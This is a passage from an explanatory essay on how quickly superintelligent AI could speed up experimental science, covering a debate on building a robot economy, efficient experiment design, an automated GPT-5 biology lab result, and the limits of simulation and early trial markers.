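He argued that inventors often succeed by tinkering, without a theory to guide them, as when people built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics. Progress also depends on unrelated industries. Modern AI runs on chips that companies first developed for video games, and nobody in the 1960s could have ordered them to help cure cancer. If the cure requires simulating a whole cell, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have had to create the modern computer industry.

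Alexander replied that there may be several ways to cure cancer, and that the systems would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the systems still need experiments and a great deal of practical experience, but they get that experience faster because there are about a million of them, they think around 50 times as fast as people, and they learn more from each trial. Since he agrees that they must learn by doing, he can accept that they start without much of the tacit knowledge they need.

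To estimate the speed, Alexander used the American car factories that switched to making bombers in the Second World War. The factories were producing a bomber an hour about three years after the first decision, despite many silly mistakes. He thought superintelligent managers could convert car factories to robot production in a third of the time. Patel objected that robots are more complicated than bombers.

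Both sides used SpaceX as an example. Alexander said it had moved several times faster than NASA with fewer resources, partly because Elon Musk pushed workers to speed up each part. He said a superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to every part. Patel answered that the company still needed two decades of experiments that failed in ways nobody had expected.

When Kokotajlo asked how long it would take to build a robot economy that could survive without people, Patel guessed it would take until about 2040, a little over ten years from the scenario's starting point. Kokotajlo's estimate was about one year. They agreed that the timeline would depend on how fast factories and laboratories could work, but neither had a measurement of that speed. Historical cases can't settle the question because they all had human managers.

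### Ways to shorten the wait

Choosing better experiments can save a lot of time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 ingredients in a mixture kills a culture of cells, and each test takes a week. Testing the ingredients one at a time could take 999 weeks, or about 19 years. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, takes ten weeks.

An even better method takes one week. A researcher numbers the ingredients from 0 to 999 in binary, which needs ten digits, and makes ten mixtures. The first contains every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second contains every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and so on. The researcher tests all ten at the same time. The pattern of dead and living cultures gives the poison's number in binary, with a dead culture for each 1.

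No choice of experiments could reduce the wait below one week. Real biology is also usually more complicated, since two ingredients may be harmful only together, or a culture may die for some other reason. But the example shows that people who test things in an obvious order can waste nearly all their time.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated biology laboratories, reported using GPT-5 to look for a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the protein's cost per gram by 40% compared with the previous best. If each test took four hours, running 36,000 of them one at a time would take more than 16 years.

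The result shows that a language model can run a productive series of experiments when robots do most of the handling. People still prepared and loaded the materials. The experiments suited automation because they were small, quick and easy to score, and the main result concerned a single protein. It is harder to say how much GPT-5's judgement contributed, because the 40% figure compares its best mixture with earlier published work, not with what human scientists or ordinary optimisation software would have found with the same robots and number of tests.

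A hypothetical project shows how these savings combine. It has ten rounds, each with eight months of planning and analysis followed by a four-month experiment. The last column adds a trial with a five-year wait.

| How the work is done | Research only | Research and trial |
|---|---|---|
| At human speed | 10 years | 15 years |
| Thinking is 100 times as fast | 3.4 years | 8.4 years |
| Better choices also halve the number of rounds | 1.7 years | 6.7 years |
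| More parallel work cuts the rounds to three | 1 year | 6 years |

The research becomes ten times as fast, which happens to match Amodei's guess, but the whole project becomes only two and a half times as fast. Making the agent think a million times as fast instead of a hundred would save less than three months in any row.

Simulation could replace some of the remaining experiments. Alexander expects a superintelligence to have much better simulations than people do, and engineers already test many aircraft designs on computers before building anything. This works because they know the equations for air flow and can check the results in a wind tunnel. Drugs are harder to simulate because nobody knows all the relevant reactions in the body. Kelly adds that people have to test a simulation against the real process, which takes as long as that process does. This is true of a new simulation,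 but one that has passed many such tests can save time on later projects, as AlphaFold does.

A doctor can also look for an early sign of the final result, such as a change in the blood after six months. Amodei thinks reliable early signs of ageing may be what research on longer lifespans most needs, since otherwise each trial could last decades. But an early sign can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with those heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a trial found that patients who took them were more likely to die than those who did not. Somebody has to wait for the final result at least once to find out whether an early sign can be trusted. For some diseases, old trial records may already contain that result, and an agent that held them all could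 check without waiting again.
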